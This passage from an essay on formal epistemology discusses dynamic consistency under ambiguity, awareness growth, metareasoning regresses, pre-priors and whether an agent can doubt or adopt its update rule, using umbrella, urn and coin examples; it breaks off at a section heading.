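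An updateless agent avoids the problem by planning to bet on red and doing so. Hanany and Klibanoff want the agent to keep updating, but in a way that fits its plan. Their agent conditionalizes only some of its priors, and its plan and the options it had determine which ones. If it planned to bet on red, it can keep the priors on which red is at least as likely as black. After the agent learns "not yellow", these priors give red a probability between 1/2 and 2/3 and black a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. The agent compares the bets by their lowest probability of winning, which is 1/2 for red and 1/3 for black, so it still bets on red.

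In a second version of the game, yellow loses. In advance, betting on black has a guaranteed value of 1/3, while betting on red might be worth nothing, so the agent plans to bet on black. After learning "not yellow", it faces the same two bets as in the first game. An agent whose response depended only on the evidence and the remaining options would have to rank the bets the same way in both games, so it would break one of its plans. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent instead keeps the priors under which black is at least as likely as red.

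With only two bets, the agent can avoid this dependence on the plan by updating to a probability of exactly 1/2 for each colour in both games, since it is then indifferent and can stick to either plan. This fails if we add a third bet that pays 0.6 of the prize whether the colour is black or red. The best plans stay the same, but an agent at 1/2 would abandon them for the third bet. To keep to its plans, it needs a probability of at least 0.6 for black in one game and for red in the other.

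Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had seemed to rule out this approach. Roughly, they proved that if an agent is dynamically consistent and satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, its beliefs must be ordinary probabilities that it updates by conditionalization. The theorem therefore excludes preferences like those in the urn example, which violate the sure-thing principle because changing what yellow pays changes which bet the agent prefers.

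Hanany and Klibanoff avoid the theorem by requiring only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as any available alternative that gives the same results where the evidence is false. Earlier writers required the agent to preserve its ranking of all such alternatives, including ones it would never choose. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule of the kind they consider can meet this stronger requirement for every agent that judges by worst cases.

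Other economists keep dynamic consistency by restricting the set of priors. In *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information*, the agent's set must be *rectangular*. Roughly, the set must contain every combination of a probability the agent allows for the evidence with probabilities it allows given that evidence. In the urn, such a set would combine a probability of 0 for yellow with certainty of black given "not yellow", which allows for an urn containing only black balls. The agent would then plan to bet on black from the start and never reverse, but only by using priors that contradict the one thing it knows about the urn.

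The worst-case rule matters here as well as the number of priors. An agent could instead prefer one bet to another only when all its priors agree. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) calls it "a kind of 'folk theorem'" that conditionalizing every prior is dynamically consistent for such an agent. In the urn example, its priors disagree about black and red both before and after it hears "not yellow", so it has no preference to reverse, but its preferences also don't determine which bet to make.

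Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, an agent updates its beliefs so that they support the policy it has already chosen. Their agent discards a prior on which there are no red balls because it planned to bet on red, although nothing it has seen counts against that prior. They acknowledge that we can therefore view dynamic consistency as "a rationalization property". The rule helps the agent keep to its plan, but the updated beliefs are a poor report of the evidence, because how likely the agent says red is would depend on which bet it had planned to make.

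### Possibilities the prior left out

An agent can't choose a response in advance to something it has never thought of. Suppose the umbrella-carrier has decided to take the umbrella only when the barometer reads "low", then finds the needle pointing to "change", a word it didn't know was on the dial. Its policy doesn't cover this reading. Or suppose the needle is at "low", but the agent sees a screwdriver on the hall table and thinks for the first time that someone might have tampered with the barometer. Under its policy, it should still take the umbrella, but it chose that policy using a prior that didn't include tampering.

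Philosophers call this *awareness growth*. Conditionalization doesn't cover it, because the agent has no old credence in the new possibility. A natural extension is *Reverse Bayesianism*, which requires the ratios between the agent's old credences to stay the same. Pettigrew gives a counterexample in which you have a credence of 1/3 each in your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then discover that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You divided your credence equally before because you had no relevant information, and you still have none, so you might reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four positions. But your credence that Jan is a liberal would then be twice your credence that she is a conservative, when the two were equal before.

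The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives another counterexample. You are staying in Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 1/2 that it is the landlord and 1/2 that it is Bob, who is a tenant, so your credence that it is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" have to stay equally likely, your credence that the singer is the other tenant must be zero, which seems wrong.

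Pettigrew also asks whether the arguments for planning to conditionalize can show how to respond to awareness growth. One difficulty is that you can't consciously plan for a possibility you haven't thought of, so he suggests treating the plan as a disposition instead. But Brown's argument requires the agent to calculate the plan's expected utility by its prior, and the states in that prior don't specify how the agent's awareness will grow. The argument therefore doesn't constrain the agent.

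We could fill the gap by extending the prior to cover the new possibilities while leaving the old credences unchanged. Brown's argument then implies that the agent must keep all its old credences, which is too strict. We would also be assuming that the old credences are the right ones to judge by, which is what we wanted to find out. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

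This matters for updateless agents because they rely on their prior for so long. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of new possibilities. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of them. It then switches to whichever policy is best under that prior, among those compatible with what it has already done.

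The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The other driver moves first, but can perfectly predict how you will respond. Suppose you get 1 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only you do, and −10 if you crash. The best policy seems to be never to swerve, since the other driver will foresee this and swerve first. But you haven't considered that some drivers keep going whatever they predict. This occurs to you only when you see the other driver keep going.

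If you are closed-minded, you keep going and crash, but if you are open-minded, you ask what probability you should have given such reckless drivers at the start. If that probability is c, never swerving is worth 1 − 11c and being willing to swerve is worth −1, so you should swerve if c is above about 0.18. You compare the policies using the new prior, as an updateless agent would have done at the beginning, without conditionalizing on having seen the other driver keep going.

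An ordinary driver who foresees that you will swerve once you think of reckless drivers can exploit this by keeping going to make you think of them. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that, in general, no agent can both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. The paper considers a version that changes its plan only when doing so would not leave it open to exploitation, but favors the simpler open-minded version. One concern behind the work is that advanced AI systems might make commitments before they have thought of everything relevant.

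A critic in the discussion objected that open-minded agents would still race to commit to surprising strategies, because each could expect the others to revise their priors and give way. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives way only when it would have wanted to if it had been aware of the possibility from the start. But others can still manipulate the agent if its new prior gives high credence to every strange opponent that someone brings to its attention. *Open-minded updatelessness* leaves open which principles the agent should use to set its priors, and allows that the agent may revise those principles too.

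## When is thinking itself a choice, and where does the regress stop?

An open-minded agent that meets a reckless driver has to work out a new prior and compare its policies again before the cars collide. Decision theory usually ignores the time this takes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, observes that under the standard theory an agent should maximize expected utility by its current beliefs, and that the theory doesn't cover any further deliberation.

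Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to follow his theory fully, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking, or would that entail paradox?"

The umbrella-carrier faces a small version of this problem. Getting from "low" to 0.632 takes arithmetic, and the agent could spend that time walking instead. If the agent can either do the arithmetic or skip it, doing it is an act, and we can ask what it is worth.

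### The value of a computation

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which reasoning to do. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an influential account of it in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). In their theory, a computation changes nothing outside the agent, so it is worth doing only if it leads to a better act. The value of a computation c is the expected improvement in the act the agent finally takes, minus the cost of computing:

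$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the act chosen after } c] - \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the act chosen now}] - \text{cost}(c).$$

For the agent on the stairs, calculating the posterior and acting on it raises expected utility by 0.6, from 7.0 to 7.6. If the delay lowers expected utility by 0.4, the value of the computation is 0.2 and the agent should calculate, but if the delay lowers it by 0.7, the value is −0.1 and the agent shouldn't.

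All of the 0.6 comes from the "low" reading. After "high", the calculation only confirms that the agent should leave the umbrella. After "low", which has a probability of 0.38, it leads the agent to take the umbrella, which is worth about 1.58 more than leaving it. An agent that calculated only after "low" would get the same improvement while calculating 38% as often. Even with 0.7 deducted for each calculation, it would gain about 0.33 on average.

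### Deciding whether to decide

It is unclear, though, how the agent could know that the calculation is worth 0.6 before doing it. To get that figure, we had to find the best act after each reading. An agent that has done this already knows to take the umbrella on "low" and leave it on "high", so it has nothing left to calculate. If calculating lowers the agent's payoff by 0.7, it does the calculation before finding out that it wasn't worth doing.

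The agent could make a rough estimate instead. But estimating also takes effort, and there may be several ways to do it, so the agent seems to need another decision about whether and how to estimate. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, sets out this regress as a series of decision problems. His example is saving for retirement, but in the umbrella case, the options in the first problem, D₀, are taking the umbrella and leaving it. D₁ adds ways of deliberating about D₀, such as calculating the posterior. D₂ adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on. Every later problem seems to be an incomplete description of the agent's situation for the same reason D₀ was.

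The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the idea that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. That planning would also need intelligent planning before it, and so on without end, so Ryle concluded that the idea was absurd.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress isn't always a fault. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, which means each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on for ever. Nobody thinks this makes the assumption absurd, and common knowledge has equivalent definitions that don't mention infinity. For decisions, Mongin proposes that the regress is harmless if the recommendation stops changing from some level upwards.

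In *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), the philosopher Holly Smith asks whether there is a regress problem at all. People do stop deliberating and act, so the problem, if there is one, is to explain what makes it rational to stop thinking at one level when thinking at the next level might have led to a different choice.

### A rule that keeps losing to a cheaper one

Mongin applies his test to optimization. He writes, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost," and illustrates this with a model adapted from his 1988 work with Bernard Walliser. A firm sets its output according to the wage rate, and it pays programmers at that same rate to work out the best output. At the first level, the firm finds the rule that gives the highest profit at each wage, ignoring the programmers' pay. At the second level, it subtracts their pay and looks for the best rule again, but ignores the cost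 of this second search. At the third level, it includes that cost but ignores the cost of the third search.

He then assumes that a rule takes more resources to run if it contains more distinct decisions. Under this assumption, the regress never settles unless the first-level rule makes the same decision in every case.

The barometer example shows why. The first-level rule, "take the umbrella on low, leave it on high", contains two decisions. Suppose running it subtracts 0.4 from the payoff, while running a rule with only one decision subtracts 0.1. If the needle is at "low", the two-decision rule is worth 5.3 − 0.4 = 4.9. "Always take it" leads to the same act but is worth 5.3 − 0.1 = 5.2. If the needle is at "high", "never take it" is better by the same 0.3.

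| Level | Best choice on "low" | Best choice on "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the umbrella | Leave it |
| 2 | Adopt "always take it" | Adopt "never take it" |
| 3 | Adopt "choose 'always take it' on any reading" | Adopt "choose 'never take it' on any reading" |

The second-level rule also treats the two readings differently, so it loses to something simpler at the third level in the same way, and this continues forever.

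Mongin's result is less damaging in this example than it sounds. As long as all the one-decision rules take the same effort, the agent takes the umbrella on "low" and leaves it on "high" at every level. Only the procedure keeps changing, so someone who cares only about acts could say that the regress has converged. But a rule like "always take it" is meant to save work, and it is the best rule on "low" only because taking the umbrella is the best act on "low". An agent that knows this has already done the work.

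The result also depends on Mongin's assumption that the wage affects the cost of programming at every level. He says the regress would change completely if it didn't. He presents the model as an argument that optimizing is sometimes irrational, rather than as a proof that it is impossible.

Economists have told Mongin that the regress doesn't matter, because real people reason through only a few levels. He replies that a principle of choice should give the same answer when we also apply it to how we used it, a property he calls *reflective coherence*. An economist who claims that people optimize up to some level and no further has admitted that those people may not really be optimizing.

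### A complete list of options

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by making the regress the modeller's problem instead of the agent's. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so its information determines which option is better, but it doesn't know what that information implies.

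Lipman represents this as ordinary uncertainty. The agent gives some credence to the number being prime and some to it not being prime, although one of these is logically impossible. Computing rules out the impossible state, much as a barometer reading rules out a column of the table. Lipman traces the approach to Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage.

Now the agent has more options, such as trying to factor the number on a calculator. It may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so there is more uncertainty to represent. It could reduce this uncertainty by buying a book of algorithms, but it may not know whether the book is any good. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U(O)) the set of options that includes every way of reducing that uncertainty. Lipman looks for a fixed point, where

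$$O = D(U(O)).$$

At such a point, the list of options is complete, because everything the agent could do to improve its choice is already on it.

Adding levels one at a time and taking the limit does not, in general, reach the fixed point. Suppose a computation has infinitely many possible results, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. An agent could then follow the procedure "do this computation, and if you get result n, do a computation that first becomes available at level n". This never takes more than two steps, but it can require computations from every level, so it isn't available at any finite level. It becomes an option only once we have the whole sequence, and then the agent can be uncertain about it too.

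Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, using the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond infinity. A procedure can take different courses depending on what its computations return, but there is a ceiling on how many. If the sequence of levels is long enough compared with this ceiling, each procedure draws only on levels below some point short of the limit. Every procedure available at the limit was then already available at some earlier level, so the list is complete.

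The proof also needs a restriction on what a single computation can reveal. If every function of the states counted as a computation, there would be at least as many computations as sets of states. A set always has more subsets than members, so the states could never represent all the uncertainty about the options. Lipman's restriction is loose, since it lets one computation depend on infinitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, as long as there is some upper limit. With tighter restrictions, including a cap on the number of steps and finitely many results for each computation, the ordinary limit is enough.

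Once the list is complete, Lipman assumes that the agent picks whatever it perceives to be best, since choosing anything else would be strange. An economist can then, without contradiction, model an agent with limited reasoning as choosing the "optimal" procedure.

"Optimal" is a weak standard here, though, because the choice only has to fit the agent's gut feeling about how much calculating would help. If the agent feels that calculating the posterior would improve its walk by 0.5, it would calculate when the effort subtracts 0.4 from its payoff and skip the calculation when the effort subtracts 0.7. If its gut feeling were 0.1, it would skip the calculation in both cases, and that choice would also be optimal in Lipman's model. Lipman takes these first impressions as given and says that explaining where they come from is an important and difficult problem. He also proves that a complete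 list exists but doesn't show how to construct it. And no procedure on the list can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself.

So Lipman's and Mongin's results are compatible. Lipman shows that a modeller can list everything an agent might do, including every way it might think. Mongin shows that a procedure for choosing may fail its own standard once we count the time and effort it takes. An agent could therefore have a complete list of options and still have no procedure that meets its own standard.

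Thorstad doubts that these long hierarchies describe the problems real agents face, because each new level takes much more work to solve than the one before and the benefits soon shrink. This seems right for the umbrella-carrier, which has little to gain from thinking about how to think about a barometer. But an agent can't use this point to decide where to stop, because finding the level where the benefits run out is another problem of the same kind.

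### Stopping at a habit

The agent could avoid all this by following the rule "take the umbrella on low" without asking whether to follow it. The rule has an expected value of 7.6 and requires no arithmetic. Someone else can justify the habit by observing that it works well with this barometer in this climate, even if the agent has never made that observation.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their research group defend simple rules of this kind, which they call *fast and frugal heuristics*. They argue that optimizing while counting the cost of information leads to an infinite regress, since the agent has to decide how much information to use in deciding. But Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, argues that the group's heuristics can also produce an endless series of decisions about how to decide. Unlike an agent with one habit, an agent with several heuristics for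 different situations needs some way of picking between them.

Mongin describes another way to stop the regress, in which the agent optimizes up to a certain level and then, at every higher level, accepts the rule from the level below. The regress settles immediately, but only because the agent has stopped optimizing, and the routine may be very inefficient. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney defends a similar stopping point for uncertainty about norms, where at least one norm applies to every agent regardless of what the agent believes.

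Researchers who build agents that select their own computations also rely on a stopping point of this kind. In *Learning to select computations*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017) note that selecting computations perfectly is itself intractable, and they propose a learning algorithm that finds an approximate rule.

Their method uses two values that are easier to estimate than the true value of a computation. The *myopic* value is what the computation would be worth if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. The value of perfect information is what it would be worth to know everything relevant to the choice. The true value lies between the two, because the agent may compute more before acting but can never do better than if it knew everything relevant.

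The gap can be wide. Suppose the umbrella-carrier has no barometer but can recall similar mornings. Each memory points to rain or to dry weather, and each is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. One memory of rain raises its credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.44, which is still too low to take the umbrella. So the myopic value of recalling one morning is zero, even ignoring the time and effort it takes. Two memories of rain raise its credence to 0.60, which is enough. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore never recall the first morning, although an agent prepared to recall two expects to gain about 0.25. By comparison, knowing the weather for certain would be worth 1.8.

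Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested the learned approach on three problems of increasing difficulty: when to stop computing, how to divide computation between competing options, and how to plan. They report nearly optimal performance on all three. In an emergency management scenario, the method was still useful after they counted the overhead of metareasoning, which is what starts the regress. These results are good evidence that the regress needn't stop anyone from building a useful agent, but they don't answer Mongin, because a learning algorithm found the agent's selection rule and the researchers chose that algorithm.

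### Is a wrong answer rational if thinking would have cost too much?

Suppose doing the calculation lowers the agent's utility by 2. That is more than the 1.58 the agent could gain from the result after "low", so it is right to skip the calculation. Its credence in rain stays at 0.3, although conditionalization requires 0.632, and it leaves the umbrella behind.

A common view in the study of bounded rationality, which Thorstad traces to the economist Herbert Simon, is that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard, leaving the umbrella is rational. If the same standard applied to belief, the credence of 0.3 would be rational too.

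Thorstad objects that this view requires the same verdict on an act, the deliberation behind it and the choice of how to deliberate, though the three may deserve different ones. He discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, because they treat "$1.00 more" as "$1.00", but it costs 5 cents. People who never trusted a quick answer would spend far too much time calculating, so a good policy for when to trust one will sometimes let a mistake through. People tend not to make this mistake when the puzzle uses different numbers, which is some evidence that they have such a policy. The answer of 10 cents is still wrong, even if it was reasonable not to check it.

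The same distinction lets us say both that the umbrella-carrier was right not to calculate and that 0.3 isn't the credence its evidence supports. If updating were simply an act, and we judged it only by its advantages and disadvantages, it would be hard to make the second claim.

### The first procedure

An agent can choose many of its computations, but not all of them. Lipman notes that if every computation takes at least some fixed amount of time, an agent with a deadline can perform only a limited number of them. Mongin points out that infinitely many stages of reasoning could fit into a finite time if each were short enough, as when each takes half as long as the one before, but real computations don't speed up like this. The agent therefore can't have selected the first procedure it runs by running an earlier one. That first procedure may be a reflex, a habit, a rule that a designer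 installed or a gut feeling about what is worth thinking about. The agent may be able to examine it later, but will need to use some procedure to do so.

Fixed machinery also remains inside each computation the agent chooses. In models of metareasoning, the agent chooses between running one of the available computations and stopping to act. The model specifies how the result of each computation changes the agent's beliefs. The umbrella-carrier can decide whether working out its credence in rain is worth the effort, but it doesn't choose the answer of 0.632, just as someone who decides to multiply 17 by 23 doesn't choose 391.

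## Is a theory of updating itself a belief that can be updated?

The umbrella-carrier can't choose the result of its calculation, but it can doubt that it did the right calculation. Suppose it is 90% confident that conditionalization is the correct way to update on a barometer reading, and a friend whose judgement it respects says this is a mistake. Perhaps it should become less confident, but to work out how much less, it must use either the rule it has begun to doubt or another rule that it thinks is probably wrong.

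This difficulty is minor if the agent is unsure which rule will forecast the world best, because probability theory handles that kind of doubt easily. Doubt about which rule the agent ought to follow is much harder to handle.

### Rules as forecasters

A coin of unknown bias has landed heads three times in a row. Rule A is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. It divides the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two, which gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the next toss. Rule B always gives heads a probability of 0.4. The agent thinks one of the rules has the chances right and gives each a weight of 0.5.

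| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A is right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rule B is right | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The coin lands heads. The agent deletes the "tails" column and rescales, which raises rule A's weight to 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Rule A now gives heads a probability of 5/6, rule B still gives it 0.4, and the agent's credence in heads on the next toss is 0.689.

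The agent seems to have changed its mind about how to update, but all it has done is conditionalize. Each rule gives a probability for the next toss after every possible history. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a probability for every sequence of future tosses:

$$P_A(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_A(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The agent's prior over sequences is the average, 0.5 P_A + 0.5 P_B. Someone who had never heard of either rule, but who had this prior and conditionalized, would make the same forecasts toss by toss. Even rule B, which ignores the evidence, is what conditionalization gives someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.4. So the agent was unsure about the coin but never about the rule that updated the weights.

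### Adding more levels

The agent could try to doubt that rule too. Suppose it wonders whether it should have moved the weights only half as far, taking A to 0.583. Its credence in heads on the next toss would then be 0.653 instead of 0.689. It gives each of the two rules a weight of 0.5, and the coin lands heads again. The original rule, which gave heads a credence of 0.689, now has a weight of 0.689 / (0.689 + 0.653), or 0.513.

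The agent has again conditionalized, this time one level up. Each of the two ways of moving the weights also assigns a probability to every sequence of tosses, so their average is another single prior. The same thing happens at the third and fourth levels. If the agent stops at some level and conditionalizes there, the whole structure is equivalent to one larger prior. If it instead doubts the rule at every level, the levels never end, as with decisions about how to decide, and it never reaches a rule for moving the weights below.

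Doubt at every level need not drive a credence towards zero. Suppose the agent is only 90% sure of the method behind its 0.632 credence in rain. Multiplying 0.632 by 0.9 gives 0.569. If the agent is only 90% sure of that correction, multiplying again gives 0.512, and so on towards zero. But the same calculation would take its credence in dry weather to zero, and the two credences have to add up to 1. The multiplication leaves out the possibility that the method is faulty and it rains anyway. It also counts the same doubt repeatedly if the agent had already allowed for a faulty method when it arrived at 0.632.

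The collapse into a larger prior is easy to arrange, so we can learn only a limited amount from it. *Superconditioning* (2024) represents changes of credence as conditionalization in a more detailed probability space, even when no proposition in the agent's own space expresses what it learned. Suppose the umbrella-carrier's credence in rain jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 for no reason it can name. We can add a proposition X that has probability 0.84 if it will rain and 0.04 if it won't. Conditionalizing on X then gives rain a probability of 0.252/0.28 = 0.9. X is a formal device that may mean nothing to the agent, and describing the jump as conditionalization doesn't make it a good response to anything.

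### Beliefs about where a prior came from

A larger prior determines how the weights move, but the agent also needs starting weights. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that a person's prior must have come from somewhere, and that the person can have beliefs about its origin. To represent these beliefs, his *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) introduces *pre-priors*, which assign probabilities to ordinary events, such as rain, and also to which prior the agent will receive.

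Hanson calls an agent *pre-rational* if its prior and pre-prior fit together. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains this as treating the details of one's own creation like an update. For a single agent with pre-prior q and prior p, the requirement is that for every event E,

$$p(E) = q(E \mid \text{the agent received } p).$$

Suppose a designer gave the umbrella-carrier a prior credence in rain of either 0.3 or 0.6. The requirement holds if the designer looked up the local climate and chose 0.3 for places where it rains on 30% of days and 0.6 for places where it rains on 60%. The pre-prior probability of rain, given that the agent received 0.3, is then 0.3.

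Now suppose the designer chose the agent's prior by tossing a coin instead. The toss has no connection with the weather, so the pre-prior probability of rain is the same whichever prior the agent received, and it can't equal both 0.3 and 0.6. If it is 0.45, both versions of the agent would have to move to 0.45 to become pre-rational. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives the example of an AI whose general optimism depends on a number that a drunk programmer typed in. On Hanson's view, an AI that learns this should come to agree with the versions of itself that might have had a different number.

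If the agent learned about the designer's coin toss and conditionalized using its own prior, its probability of rain would stay at 0.3, because that prior treats the toss as unrelated to rain. Only the pre-prior gives the agent a reason to change that probability.

Hanson uses the requirement to argue that pre-rational agents who agree about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. Two umbrella-carriers who start at 0.3 and 0.6, and who both believe the story about the coin, can't both be pre-rational. But an agent that doubts its prior can also ask where its pre-prior came from. Under Hanson's proposal, the agent can question its prior, but the pre-prior and the use of conditionalization to get from one to the other stay fixed. A critic could add that every prior comes from some process that nobody checked for accuracy, so an agent can't demand a vetted origin at every stage.

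### Rules as norms

The friend who calls conditionalization a mistake may agree with the agent about every coin and barometer, but she claims that the agent should respond to evidence differently.

To update a claim by conditionalizing on an observation, an agent needs to know how likely the observation would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. "The chance of heads is 0.8" gives a probability for heads, but "conditionalizing is correct" doesn't. The coin lands heads just as often whether or not anyone ought to conditionalize, so an agent with a credence of 0.9 that conditionalizing is correct would stay at 0.9 however the coin landed.

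A poor record does not necessarily count against a norm. The agent with the backwards barometer did worse by conditionalizing than it would have by ignoring the instrument, but the natural thing to blame was its prior. Someone could connect the norm to observations by holding that the correct rule is whichever has the best record, but that is another claim about what agents ought to do, and the agent could doubt it too.

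Averaging also loses its justification. The agent gave the coin a credence of 0.6 because it thought the chance was either 0.8 or 0.4. After a "low" reading, conditionalization requires the agent to move to 0.632, and a rival norm might require it to stay at 0.3. If the agent is 90% confident in conditionalization, the weighted average is 0.599. Neither norm recommends 0.599, so the agent would need a further norm requiring it to average.

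The friend's remark is an observation, though. Suppose she would call conditionalization a mistake with probability 0.8 if it were one and 0.2 if it weren't. If the agent conditionalizes on her remark, its confidence in conditionalization falls from 0.9 to 0.692, but it has again used conditionalization to make the revision. The opinions of people who have thought about a norm can thus give it a likelihood of sorts. But if the norm is true in every possible case, as a theorem is, ordinary probability theory requires a credence of 1 in it, which her remark couldn't lower. To have any doubt about the norm, the agent must treat an impossible case as possible, as Lipman's agent does with the 500-digit number.

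In *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, Bradley (2019) asks whether evidence of this kind should count. Adam Elga once defended the view that people should become less confident when someone they respect disagrees with them. Many colleagues he respected disagreed with that view, so according to the view itself, he should have become less confident in it. Elga responded that the view did not apply to itself. Michael Titelbaum extended the exemption to every true claim about what rationality requires. He thinks people should have credence 1 in such claims, whatever anyone tells them.

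If Titelbaum is right and conditionalization is correct, the umbrella-carrier should ignore its friend and should never have been at 0.9. David Christensen finds this hard to accept, because someone who is only moderately reliable when thinking about philosophy has no obvious reason to think they can't be wrong on this one topic.

Bradley agrees with Christensen that evidence can make it rational to doubt any rule. He thinks ordinary rules have exceptions, including cases where the agent rationally disbelieves the rule. Spelling out all the exceptions leads to a single, possibly infinite "Uber-rule" that applies to every agent. Misleading evidence can make it rational for agents to lose confidence in even this rule, but it still applies to them. Unlike Titelbaum, who fixes what a rational agent believes about the norms, Bradley lets those beliefs change under a fixed rule.

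### A rule on a list of beliefs

If an agent can doubt a rule that governs it, believing a rule must be different from using it. The classic illustration comes from logic. In 1895, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a Tortoise who accepts two statements, A and B, about a triangle:

- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal some third length.

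The Tortoise won't yet accept Z, the claim that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and Achilles writes C in his notebook, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects millions more.

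The Tortoise needs to draw a conclusion from the premises he has, but each rule that Achilles offers him just becomes another premise.

The umbrella-carrier could be in the same position. Suppose we give it a credence of 1 in the claim that it should have a credence of 0.632 in rain after seeing "low". When it sees "low", its credence in rain will stay at 0.3 unless some part of the agent responds to beliefs of this kind by adjusting its credences.

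*Created Already In Motion*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies Carroll's point to minds in general. It uses the word "dynamic" for something that happens in a mind, as opposed to data the mind stores. No argument can give a dynamic to a rock. A mind might prove that it would be better off with different source code, but the proof won't help unless the mind already tends to replace its code with code it believes is better.

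One reader objected that a mind would need a second dynamic to run the first, and a third to run the second. Yudkowsky replied that dynamics are processes, not statements, so they don't need further instructions. That seems right, and it stops the regress. Another reader pointed out that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you have started in the right place. Carroll's story gives us reason to think that an agent must run some update rule it didn't select by argument, but not that the rule must be conditionalization.

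### Can an agent adopt conditionalization?

In 1974 the philosopher Saul Kripke used Carroll's point against W. V. Quine, who had argued that people could revise even the laws of logic in response to experience, for example to simplify quantum mechanics. In an example that Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote, Kripke imagines someone who doesn't see that a universal statement implies each of its instances, but who will accept any hypothesis Kripke gives him. If Kripke tells him that all ravens are black, he believes it but can't infer that a particular raven is black. Kripke then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. This doesn't help, because it is also a universal statement, so he can't apply it to the one about ravens.

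Romina Padró developed this into the *adoption problem*: people can adopt a basic logical principle only if they already reason by it, in which case they have no need to. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts 2023) begins its discussion of whether people can change their logic with this problem.

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, use the rule for castling in chess to explain how the problem arises. A player who follows the rule first checks four conditions, such as whether the squares between king and rook are empty. To conclude that she may castle, she then has to apply the general rule to her own position and infer "you may castle" from "if the conditions hold, you may castle" and "the conditions hold". If following a rule always involves these two inferences, nobody could learn to make them by following a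 rule.

Boghossian and Wright think this picture of rule-following is natural but open to challenge, and they develop a different adoption problem. The original problem also applies only to people who let a stated rule guide them. Someone might instead pick up a way of reasoning without considering it, or reading the rule might simply cause the habit. The problem also doesn't arise when an engineer installs a state estimator in a robot, because the robot doesn't have to accept a rule first.

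We can state conditionalization in the same form as the castling rule: if E is everything you have just learned, make your new credence in A equal to your old credence in A given E. To follow this rule, an agent must apply a general rule to a case, do a division and change a credence, none of which requires it to have conditionalized before. It must also notice that it has learned E, but it can do this by something like Levi's routine expansion, as when it looks at the needle and comes to believe that the needle is at "low". So an agent that already reasons logically and has enough control over its credences could adopt conditionalization much as it could learn to castle.

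An agent couldn't adopt the ability to change its beliefs in the same way. An agent that takes up conditionalization because of an argument in a textbook must first change its opinion in response to the argument, so it must already have some way of changing its opinions. But this could be a crude habit, such as believing whatever textbooks say, which the agent gives up once it has learned to conditionalize. Kripke's man can't learn his missing inference this way, because he would need it to apply any general rule he tried to learn in its place. The analogy therefore supports the claim that an agent always needs some update rule it didn't adopt by argument, but not the stronger claim that there is one update rule every agent always needs.

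A rule can be justified even if people never adopted it. Boghossian and Wright note that Quine could say that success in science supports a habit of inference, however people came to have it. Cohnitz and Nicolai likewise hold that Quine's view is consistent with the claim that people can't adopt basic reasoning skills. But Boghossian and Wright think that some logical principles must be exempt from empirical revision, because people use reasoning to decide what to revise. For updating, the nearest equivalent to these principles would be whichever rule the agent is using to weigh the evidence about its rules, and that rule could change from one occasion to another.

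### Hypotheses that judge hypotheses

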